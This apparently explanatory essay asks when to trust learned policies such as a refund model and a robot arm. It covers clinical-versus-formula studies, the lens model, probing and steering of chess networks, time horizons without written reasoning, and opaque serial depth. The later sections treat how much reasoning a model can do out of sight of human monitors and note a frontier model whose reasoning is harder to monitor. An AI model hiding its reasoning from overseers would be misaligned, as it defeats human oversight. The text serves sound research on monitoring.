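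Learned policies can be just as uneven, and a general interface hides this because Bongard will answer any question in the right format. Ding and colleagues gave Bongard and Jev the same 49,291 items from 24 public benchmarks. Bongard was far better at sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (93.1% against 79.8%). But it trailed Jev by more than three points on nine benchmarks, with some of the largest gaps on toxic language and on spotting prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model). It also tends to accept wrong worked solutions as correct. These figures all come from Bongard's developers. A shop that has seen Bongard sort complaints well has therefore learned very little about whether it can recognise a false claim.

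### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is clear and immediate, and wicked if the feedback is distorted, ambiguous or late. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue, and he spread the disease because he didn't wash his hands in between. Many of the patients then fell ill, which seemed to confirm his intuition.

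Feedback can also mislead by being one-sided. Larrick and Feiler mention managers who see how the people they hired perform, but not how the rejected candidates would have. If nearly everyone they hire has a degree from a famous university, they can't find out whether the degree predicts performance.

The refund shop has both problems. Suppose 100 claims arrive with the same kind of doctored photo, and the shop pays them all and later discovers the fraud in only five. Its records still list the other 95 as valid, so a policy trained on those records will pay the next such claim with more confidence. Much like the physician who spread typhoid, the shop also spreads fraud by paying these claims, because claimants tell others what works.

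*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015) defines the terms differently, calling an environment kind if the setting in which someone learns closely matches the setting in which they apply what they learned. A laboratory that scores a robot arm's every grasp instantly and correctly is kind in the first sense, but it is wicked in this second sense if it uses only matt boxes and the warehouse has glossy ones. Good feedback during training does not prevent this distribution shift.

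### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists have tested whether professionals who can explain their forecasts at length are more accurate than simple statistical formulas. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies, in which human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, forecast outcomes such as academic success or whether a patient would become violent. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, describes the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study Meehl reviewed, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

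The largest comparison, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction. Kahneman and Klein count 136 studies in it, of which 63 favoured mechanical prediction, 65 showed no real difference and 8 favoured the clinicians. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) examined 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

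These results don't mean that clinicians are incompetent. Most of the tasks were noisy, with many weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein think people usually find strong, simple cues if they get enough feedback, but have trouble detecting weak cues and using them consistently. They expect algorithms to do clearly better when the cues are very weak, or when the task is so predictable that people make mistakes mainly because their attention lapses, as with automatic trains at airports.

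A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg shows how much consistency matters. He had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from the 11 scales of a personality test, then fitted a regression to each clinician's answers without using the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the regressions were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

### The ceiling set by the environment

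The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how a copy can beat the original. It also shows how good any judge can get with a given set of cues. Imagine a clerk who estimates how many euros each claimant really lost, using the item's age, the number of past claims and a damage score for the photo. One regression finds the weighted sum of these cues that best predicts the true losses. Another finds the weighted sum that best predicts the clerk's estimates. The lens model equation then gives the correlation r between estimates and true losses:

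r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Re | Predictability of the environment | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the true losses |
| Rs | Consistency of the judge | How closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the clerk's estimates |
| G | Matching | Correlation between the two weighted sums, 1 if the clerk weights the cues correctly |
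| C | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | Above 0 if the clerk notices something useful that isn't among the cues, or combines them usefully in a way that a weighted sum can't |

The equation follows from the way each regression splits its variable into a weighted sum of cues and a remainder. If we scale both variables to have a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sums have standard deviations Re and Rs, and the remainders have √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²). A remainder never correlates with a weighted sum of the same cues, so the correlation between the two variables is the covariance of the weighted sums, which gives the first term, plus the covariance of the remainders, which gives the second.

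Suppose Re = 0.6, G = 1 and C = 0, so that the clerk weights every cue correctly and knows nothing beyond the cues. If the clerk is perfectly consistent, r = 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the clerk's consistency is 0.8, r falls to 0.48. More training can raise this clerk's r to 0.6 at most, and the shop would have to collect better cues to get a higher r.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics for 259 task environments (the published version of 2008 counts 249). On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. If a regression model of the judge replaces the judge, consistency becomes 1 and accuracy is matching times predictability, which averaged 0.64. The models were therefore more accurate than the judges by 0.09 on average, in line with Goldberg's result. These averages are somewhat uncertain. *A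 Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier reviews didn't properly correct for flaws such as measurement error.

In people, a low Rs is partly noise, because the same person may judge the same case differently on another day. A neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input, so a low Rs mostly means that it uses the cues in a nonlinear way or uses something outside the list. That may be an advantage. If we keep Re = 0.6, G = 1 and Rs = 0.8 but set C to 0.5, r rises from 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.72. This is above the ceiling of 0.6 because that ceiling applies only to weighted sums of the listed cues. The real limit is the accuracy that the best possible use of the whole input could achieve, which nobody knows in advance.

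The equation also doesn't capture inconsistency like Bongard's on negated questions. Across all the reworded and restructured questions Ding and colleagues tried, Bongard's answers agreed with its answers to the originals 78.9% of the time after the first stage of training and 89.0% after the second.

### What to ask about a learned policy

Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern people, but with some changes they can tell an approver what to ask the developers of a policy.

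The approver needs to know whether the input contains the cues that matter. A photo may show a cracked screen without showing who cracked it. If nothing else in the file bears on that, even a perfect policy has to guess. The robot's camera can't show how heavy a closed carton is, though a force sensor can measure the weight once the arm starts to lift. The opposite problem is a cue that appears in the training data but won't be available in use, such as a note that a clerk added after the refund was settled. A policy may score very well on old files by using such notes. Bongard's developers say they guarded against this by giving the model only the evidence available before the outcome.

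The approver should also ask whether the policy learned from outcomes or by imitation. A policy trained on clerks' past decisions also learns any mistakes they share. Goldberg's copies show that imitation can still be worthwhile. For example, if G = 0.8, Rs = 0.8 and Re = 0.6, and C is left out, a clerk reaches 0.38, a consistent copy of the clerk reaches 0.48, and a policy that learned the right weights from outcomes reaches 0.6. If the shop measures a policy only by its agreement with clerks, it can't tell whether the policy is right or just copies them well, and it would count the improvement from 0.48 to 0.6 as an error.

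Bongard's training used both methods. In the first stage, some labels came from exact calculations and others were copied from other models' answers, which is imitation. The third stage used outcomes from 29 simulated environments, including games, business simulators and computer tasks. The developers' software tried every permitted action from a given state and recorded the outcome of each, either by continuing the simulation many times or by calculating the result exactly. The developers then trained the model to predict those outcomes. The shop can't collect outcomes this way because it can't both pay and refuse the same claim, so its records contain outcomes for only some actions.

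How training scores a prediction also matters. Suppose claims of a certain kind are valid 70% of the time. If the model earns a point for each correct answer and says "valid" with probability q, its expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1−q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. If the penalty is instead the squared distance between q and the outcome (1 for valid, 0 for invalid), the expected penalty is (q−0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at q = 0.7. Ding and colleagues used cross-entropy, for which the expected penalty is also lowest when the stated probability equals the true one.

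The developers report that accuracy on a fixed panel of 16,992 questions from these environments rose from 50.6% to 64.8% during the third stage, while the Brier score, a squared-error measure on which 0 is perfect, fell from 0.482 to 0.289. Bongard also improved on questions kept out of this training, for example from 45.2% to 73.9% on one internal set of 199. But the third stage began with more supervised training on decision questions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on outcomes. Ding and colleagues say they haven't yet directly tested whether the model can judge consequences in unfamiliar environments. This is the most important gap for a shop whose refunds aren't among the 29 environments.

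The last question is how late and how noisy the feedback was. Delay is a bigger problem for people than for learned policies, because people may have forgotten the cue by the time they learn the outcome. A training file stores the cue and the outcome together, so a policy can learn as much from a charge disputed after six weeks as from one disputed the next day. But the newest cases have no outcomes yet, so the policy is always learning from slightly older cases.

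Random labeling errors are fairly harmless if there is enough data. If 90% of claims of one type are valid and a random tenth of the labels are wrong, 82% will be labeled valid. The policy's probabilities will be off, but it will still rank safe claims above doubtful ones. One-sided errors like the 95 undetected frauds are much worse, because more data of the same kind only makes the policy more confident in the wrong answer. The shop can reduce these errors by auditing a random sample of paid claims.

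### Should a reliable record be enough?

Even if a policy passes all of this, some philosophers and computer scientists think a good record isn't enough to justify trust when a lot is at stake. Their opponents draw on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say why. On this view, the nurse who senses an infection in a newborn is justified before she can name any sign of it.

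In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) extended the idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step, and called the result computational reliabilism. They list four kinds of evidence that a computation is reliable: verification and validation, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. So the approver still needs reasons, but they can be reasons to trust the process rather than reasons for each answer.

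London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine already relies on treatments that work for reasons doctors don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials showed that the drugs helped. A convincing explanation without such evidence can be dangerous. For centuries, doctors used a theory to justify bloodletting, which harmed patients.

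Rudin (2019) takes the opposite side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She wants models whose workings a person can read, rather than explanations added to opaque models afterwards. She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also denies that using readable models usually reduces accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful columns. In her best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score used in American courts, at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years.

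The clinical studies partly support both camps. The formulas won on their records, as London would expect, but they were also short enough to read, so their success is little evidence in favour of opaque networks.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the hardest case for reliabilists. In an earlier project, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home instead could have killed them. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the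 network.

A reliabilist can answer that the network was reliable at predicting deaths under the usual care, and that nobody had shown it was reliable at choosing whom to send home. This answer seems correct, and it is another example of fractionated expertise. But it doesn't help the approver much, because the approver has to know that the asthma patients are a special case before testing them separately, and here that knowledge came from the readable model.

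Relying on a record also raises what philosophers call the generality problem. Every judgment belongs to many groups of cases, and the record may differ between them. Suppose the refund policy decides 96% of 10,000 claims correctly but only 60% of the 200 claims for refurbished phones. When a new claim for a refurbished phone arrives, the approver clearly shouldn't rely on the 96%, even though it is accurate for the policy overall. The approver could narrow the group further, to refurbished phones from first-time customers with blurred photos, but there may be only ten of those. If the policy got nine of the ten right, its true accuracy on such claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. A record supports trust in a single decision only if the approver knows which past cases resemble it in the ways that matter, which takes some understanding of the task.

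Judging a model by reading it also requires understanding the subject, which is probably the best reply to Rudin. The researchers caught the asthma rule because they knew that asthma is dangerous. If a model had learned the nurses' cues for infection in newborns, including the few that point the other way in adults, a doctor who knew only the textbook might have "corrected" it and made it worse. Only outcomes could have shown whether the model or the doctor was right. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also strongest for tabular data. She has worked on image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but these are harder to read than three rules, and a robot arm has to turn camera images into movements.

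Being justified in believing a result may not be enough to justify acting on it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, accept that reliability justifies believing a medical system's results, but hold that a physician needs more before acting on them. Similarly, even if the shop is correct to refuse a customer's claim, the customer can't contest the refusal without knowing what it was based on.

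Rudin seems right about the parts of a task that a readable model can do about as well as an opaque one. That covers much of the refund case. The shop could follow TypeSafe AI's advice to ask only narrow questions, such as whether the photo shows a cracked screen, and keep the code that combines the answers with the order record to a short written rule. Clerks could check the answers quickly, and customers could read the rule. The robot arm has no such option, so trust in it has to rest more on its record. That record can justify trusting the arm with cartons and jars, because it makes thousands of grasps and the outcome of most is clear within seconds. But the arm has had no practice with hands, and nobody wants to give it any, so its record can't justify trusting it when a worker's hand is in the bin.

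## Finding out whether the policy reasons internally

When a policy's record doesn't cover a situation, such as a hand in the robot's bin, knowing how the policy chooses its actions would help. A policy that works out consequences might cope with an unfamiliar situation, while one that only matches familiar patterns probably won't. Chess is the easiest place to investigate this, because researchers know what calculation looks like in chess and can check any move with a strong program.

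### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess program's calculation a network can learn. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the winning chances after each legal move in each position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates.

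The program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted winning chances. It never tries out the opponent's replies. In blitz games against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713, so the network had clearly not captured all of Stockfish's skill.

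It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. It may have learned a huge stock of patterns, as Chase and Simon thought human masters do, or it may have learned to do something like a search inside its 16 layers, and we can't tell which from its playing strength.

### Three ways to look inside

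Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that normally combines a network with search. Researchers remove the search and study the move-proposing network, which they call Leela.

Leela has 15 layers, and every layer calculates 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The network scores a move using the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

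*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The rook's move is the third, because each player's turn counts as one move. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 before White moves the knight.

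One way to find out is probing. Researchers run the network on thousands of positions for which they know the third move, save the activations after a certain layer, and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the third move from them. They then test the probe on new positions. Jenner and colleagues' probe compares the activations h_x on the first move's destination x with the activations h_y on every other candidate square y:

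Pr(third move lands on y) ∝ exp(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_x)

Training sets the probe's matrices U and V. After layer 12, the probe identified the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. But a network can contain information it doesn't use. For example, the refund model's activations probably reveal which language the customer wrote in, which may not affect the payment.

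Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researchers make a corrupted copy of the position, for example by moving one piece so that the knight sacrifice no longer works. They run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations. Then they run it on the original position, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones. If the probability p of the right move falls sharply, the original activations there mattered to the network's choice. Jenner and colleagues measure the fall in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

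Overwriting the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the corrupted square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. A related technique, ablation, sets numbers to zero. In one part of layer 12, a single number controls how much the first move's destination draws on the third's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, even though it is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network.

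The third tool, the logit lens, shows how the preferred move changes from layer to layer. A network's output head turns the final activations into probabilities, and the lens applies it to the activations of an earlier layer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted it to Leela by setting all later layers' contributions to zero while keeping the steps that rescale the activations. In one position, the lens showed a preference for checks after layer 9 and a quiet rook move after layer 12, but the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice. In games between the layers, the last intermediate layer had a rating of 1670 and the full network 2268. The intermediate choices are somewhat artificial, since Leela never plays them.

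### How far Leela looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues' results are good evidence that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but not that it usually does. Out of 900,000 puzzles, they kept only the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. They also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several.

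*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes became less accurate with distance, and did poorly on the seventh move, though still better than on a random network. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, corrupting the squares of one line often made Leela switch to the other, as we would expect if it considers both. However, the part of layer 12 that mattered so much in sacrifices mattered much less in other patterns, and in some types of puzzle no single component of this kind had a strong effect. So Leela seems to use different mechanisms in different kinds of position, rather unlike a search program that treats every position the same way.

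In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole calculation in BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of simple units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "there is an own pawn on this square". By switching features off, they found which ones affected a move's probability and which affected each other.

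In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The tracing led to White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. When the researchers removed that pawn, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn in place but switched off the feature that registers it, the probability rose to 90.6%. They think BT4 had overestimated the need to defend. An approver could have found the same weakness without examining the network's internals, by deleting pieces one at a time and watching the output.

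Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the two leading moves in many positions. Only about 7% of the most influential features for either move were shared by both, though random sets would have shared just 0.17%. They conclude that BT4 evaluates candidate moves in parallel. This is plausible, but the network scores different moves from different squares, so the features would differ somewhat even without parallel evaluation.

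Similar evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies learned by trial and error, and their networks are recurrent, which means they carry activations from one step to the next. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) investigated whether such a network represents complete sequences of future actions and whether those sequences affect what it does. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), some groups of activations directly represent the tendency to move in a given direction, soon or later. Showing the network the first image ten times before it had to move raised its solve rate by 4.7%. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers used probes to find the planned movements and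 then altered the activations to redirect the agent. This worked far more often than altering them in random directions.

### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues show that finding look-ahead inside a chess network is not enough reason to trust its moves more. Using the logit lens, they found many "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer of the network Leela preferred the winning move but the full network played a different one. They collected 8,648 of these using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficult positions, alongside 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could clearly play the rest of the solution.

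In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last processing step of the final layer, which suggests that the network didn't just hit on it by luck in one of its 15 layers. These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. Probes found the third move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that square had an unusually large effect. In one forgotten checkmate, Leela gave the right move a probability of 5.8%. Setting the single number in layer 12 to zero reduced this to 1.0%, so much of the remaining probability came from look-ahead.

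In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

To check this, they used Stockfish 8's formulas for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much a feature would change on average if Leela played that layer's preferences:

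Δc = Σ_m π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)]

Here π(m) is the probability of move m at that layer and c is the value of the feature. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later ones increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

They then steered Leela by adding a fixed direction to its activations at layer 13 during the forward pass. They had calculated this direction to make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. With steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had got right before, so steering did more than uncover answers the network had already found. It seems to have made Leela play more boldly in general, which helps in puzzles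 because so many of them reward sacrifices.

Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of winning from a position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head estimated better chances after the right move than after the move Leela chose, so the same network contained a fairly reliable sign of its mistake.

The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. Leela's developers train its move probabilities to match the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the right move. The objective would therefore have rewarded the solution if these positions had occurred in training, but they probably never did.

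### A sound algorithm and a wrong answer

Suppose an auditor probes the refund model and finds an internal signal for whether a claimant's photo appeared in an earlier claim. Patching shows that this signal lowers the probability of payment. The mechanism is sensible, but the model may still pay such claims, for example because a later layer raises the probability for long-standing customers. To find out, the shop has to submit claims with reused photos and count how many the model accepts.

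Evidence from inside the network can still help testers decide which tests to run. After reading about the forgotten puzzles, a chess tester would try more sacrifices. The refund auditor would try reused photos from the shop's best customers, a combination that might be too rare in a random sample for anyone to notice. Internal evidence can also show that a policy may have an ability even when it gives a wrong answer, so a small change might fix the error. But steering the network creates a new policy, and Leela's 129 lost puzzles show that the shop would have to repeat its tests after such a fix.

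Disagreement between two outputs, like Leela's move choice and its value head, could serve as an alarm. The alarm would sound in 97.0% of the cases where Leela had forgotten a solution. The approver would also need to know how often it sounds when the chosen move is fine, because each false alarm would needlessly send a claim to a clerk.

All three tools require access to the activations. A shop that uses Bongard can download the model and try them, but a customer of Jev sees only the answers and probabilities. That customer can still delete an irrelevant sentence from a claim and see whether the decision changes, which is equivalent to removing the pawn from g2.

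### Minutes of human work in one forward pass

For language models, researchers have also taken a less direct approach. They switch off written reasoning and measure how difficult a task the model can still do, using the time a person would need as the measure of difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced this measure as the time horizon. A 50% time horizon of h minutes means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person h minutes. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

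P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is how long a task takes a human, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of h = 4 minutes and β = 1, the model would succeed on 73% of two-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 27% of eight-minute tasks.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Greenblatt (2025) applied this to fairly easy competition mathematics, requiring models to answer immediately. He estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. For models that did better when the prompt repeated the problem several times, he used the better score. Repetition gives the network more places to calculate in parallel, but it still can't write down intermediate results.

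The human times are the weakest part of this estimate. Greenblatt got them by asking Opus 4.5, with written reasoning, how long a typical competitor would take. If all those times are double what they should be, the true horizon is half the estimate, but the doubling time stays the same. If the model overestimates times mainly for the harder problems, the doubling time is also wrong.

Memorised facts are another problem. A person might need two minutes to work out 17⁴, while a network may have seen the answer, 83,521, many times. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses 43 benchmarks to estimate horizons without written reasoning. The wider range of tasks makes the result depend less on one kind of mathematics, but it can bring in questions that a person has to look up and a network remembers. The human times are again estimates. A long horizon therefore shows that a model can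 do in one go what takes a person several minutes, but not that it followed the steps a person would.

The shop could make a more useful version by recording how long clerks take on each claim and comparing the refund model's accuracy on quick and slow claims. If accuracy drops sharply on claims that take a clerk more than five minutes, those claims are good candidates for human review.

### A limit on hidden steps

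A network's design also limits how many steps it can perform in sequence without writing anything down. Within a forward pass, a transformer's results move only from lower layers to higher ones. To feed a result back to the first layer, a standard language model has to write it as a token and read it on the next pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something people can read.

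The operations are counted by breaking the network down into simple ones with at most two inputs each. Adding four numbers then takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. For example, consider a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 steps, so the total depth is 9 steps.

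Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits, since there may be a shorter way to do the same calculation. Input length has little effect on depth. Doubling it adds only 20 steps in the largest model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, activations of width d and an input of S tokens:

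depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 16 layers, a width of 1,024 and an input of 79 tokens, so its depth is about 16 × (40 + 7 + 17) = 1,024 sequential steps. Most of these steps are additions inside a layer. The network has only 16 rounds in which one part of the input can affect another, which is enough for a few moves of look-ahead but not for a long step-by-step search. Depth doesn't limit parallel work, so the network can still consider many possibilities at once.

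The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma model produces a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives it a depth of 608,016 if people can't interpret the intermediate versions, which is 28.6 times the depth of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can interpret them, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

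Sheffield and colleagues try to reduce the need for judgment by looking at how developers build and train a model. Roughly, they count an intermediate output as readable if it consists of ordinary tokens that the model first learned to use by imitating human text or other media, and if nobody has since changed what kind of data the tokens stand for. An approver can apply this rule before training starts. But the rule still counts reasoning as readable if later training has garbled it, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

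Sheffield and colleagues count no open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text with a depth above 17,000. Models that feed back activations instead of text could go far beyond this, because each hidden round adds the depth of another full pass. Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this could still be two or three times the depth of the models just before Astra. They think greater depth may be one reason Astra's written reasoning is much harder to monitor.

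An upper limit on depth also doesn't prove that a model will fail at a particular task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a theorem that guarantees failure on certain tasks of depth L when H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the numerical precision and n the length of the input. With small invented values of H = 8, d = 128 and p = 16, the left side is 2¹⁴. Even for L = 1, the input would need at least 2²²⁴ tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. For inputs of realistic length, researchers have to test what a single pass can do.

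The depth of the robot arm's computation depends on whether its policy carries activations over from one camera image to the next. A policy that starts afresh with each image has the depth of one forward pass. If it carries activations over, as the Sokoban agents do, each image adds a pass to the chain, so a 20-second attempt at five images a second links 100 passes. The approver should ask the developers what the policy carries over, then clear that memory halfway through some test grasps and see whether the arm moves differently.

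## Deciding whether to require written reasoning

A policy that shows no reasoning can be required to write some, either before it acts or afterwards if someone asks. If it writes its reasons beforehand, the approver can read them in time to stop the action, but writing them slows the policy down and may change how it acts. Asking for reasons afterwards leaves the action unchanged, but those reasons may have little to do with how the policy chose it.

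### One model with and without reasons

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at a given moment whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, the group has just agreed on a wrong deadline, but it should usually stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that can either answer immediately or reason in writing first. They also trained a version to give the decision directly. Of the 400 moments in their test, 38 called for the assistant to speak. The counts below follow from the error rates they report.

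| Version | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it shouldn't (of 362) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct | 37 | 358 | 0.096 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 16 | 84 | 0.536 |
| Trained to decide directly | 35 | 100 | 0.620 |
| The same trained version, reasoning first | 29 | 226 | 0.367 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for speaking and silence, so it weights them equally even though silence is the right choice far more often. The F1 score for speaking is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). For the trained direct version, this is 70/(70 + 100 + 3), or 0.40. The F1 score for silence, calculated the same way, is 0.84, so the macro-F1 is 0.62.

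The trained direct version missed 7.9% of the moments to speak, and the untrained version that reasoned first missed 57.9%. Only the direct version was trained for the task, so this gap doesn't show that reasoning makes decisions worse. Among the untrained versions, reasoning helped greatly, because the direct version spoke at almost every opportunity. None of the versions is very good. An assistant that never spoke would score 0.475, and the best version made 35 useful remarks and 100 needless interruptions.

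For an approver, the most important result is that asking for reasons changed the decisions. The first two rows use the same network weights, but the network spoke 395 times when it answered directly and 100 times when it reasoned first. The trained version spoke more often when it reasoned first, 255 times compared with 135. So if an approver switches on reasoning to find out why a fast policy acts as it does, the text describes the decisions of effectively a different policy.

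The reasoning did at least contribute to the decisions. Mendi and Bent used probes, like those used to find Leela's future moves, to predict the untrained model's decision from its activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.66 before the reasoning began, hardly better than a simple classifier given only the conversation. They did no better three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.98 at the end. In the trained direct version, a probe could predict the decision almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the conversation.

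They also cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of the decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, because the disruption alone pushed the model back towards speaking all the time. The first result alone is therefore weak evidence that the model relies heavily on what it writes, and the difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the content of the first half mattered.

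### Why training did not close the gap

Training improved the direct version a lot, but the reasoning version is harder to train because good examples of reasoning are hard to find. If somebody who already knows the right decision writes the reasons, the model learns to produce after-the-fact explanations. Mendi and Bent therefore let the untrained model reason, kept the cases in which it decided correctly, and trained it only on the final decisions. The model kept reasoning but got no better, because it could already solve those cases.

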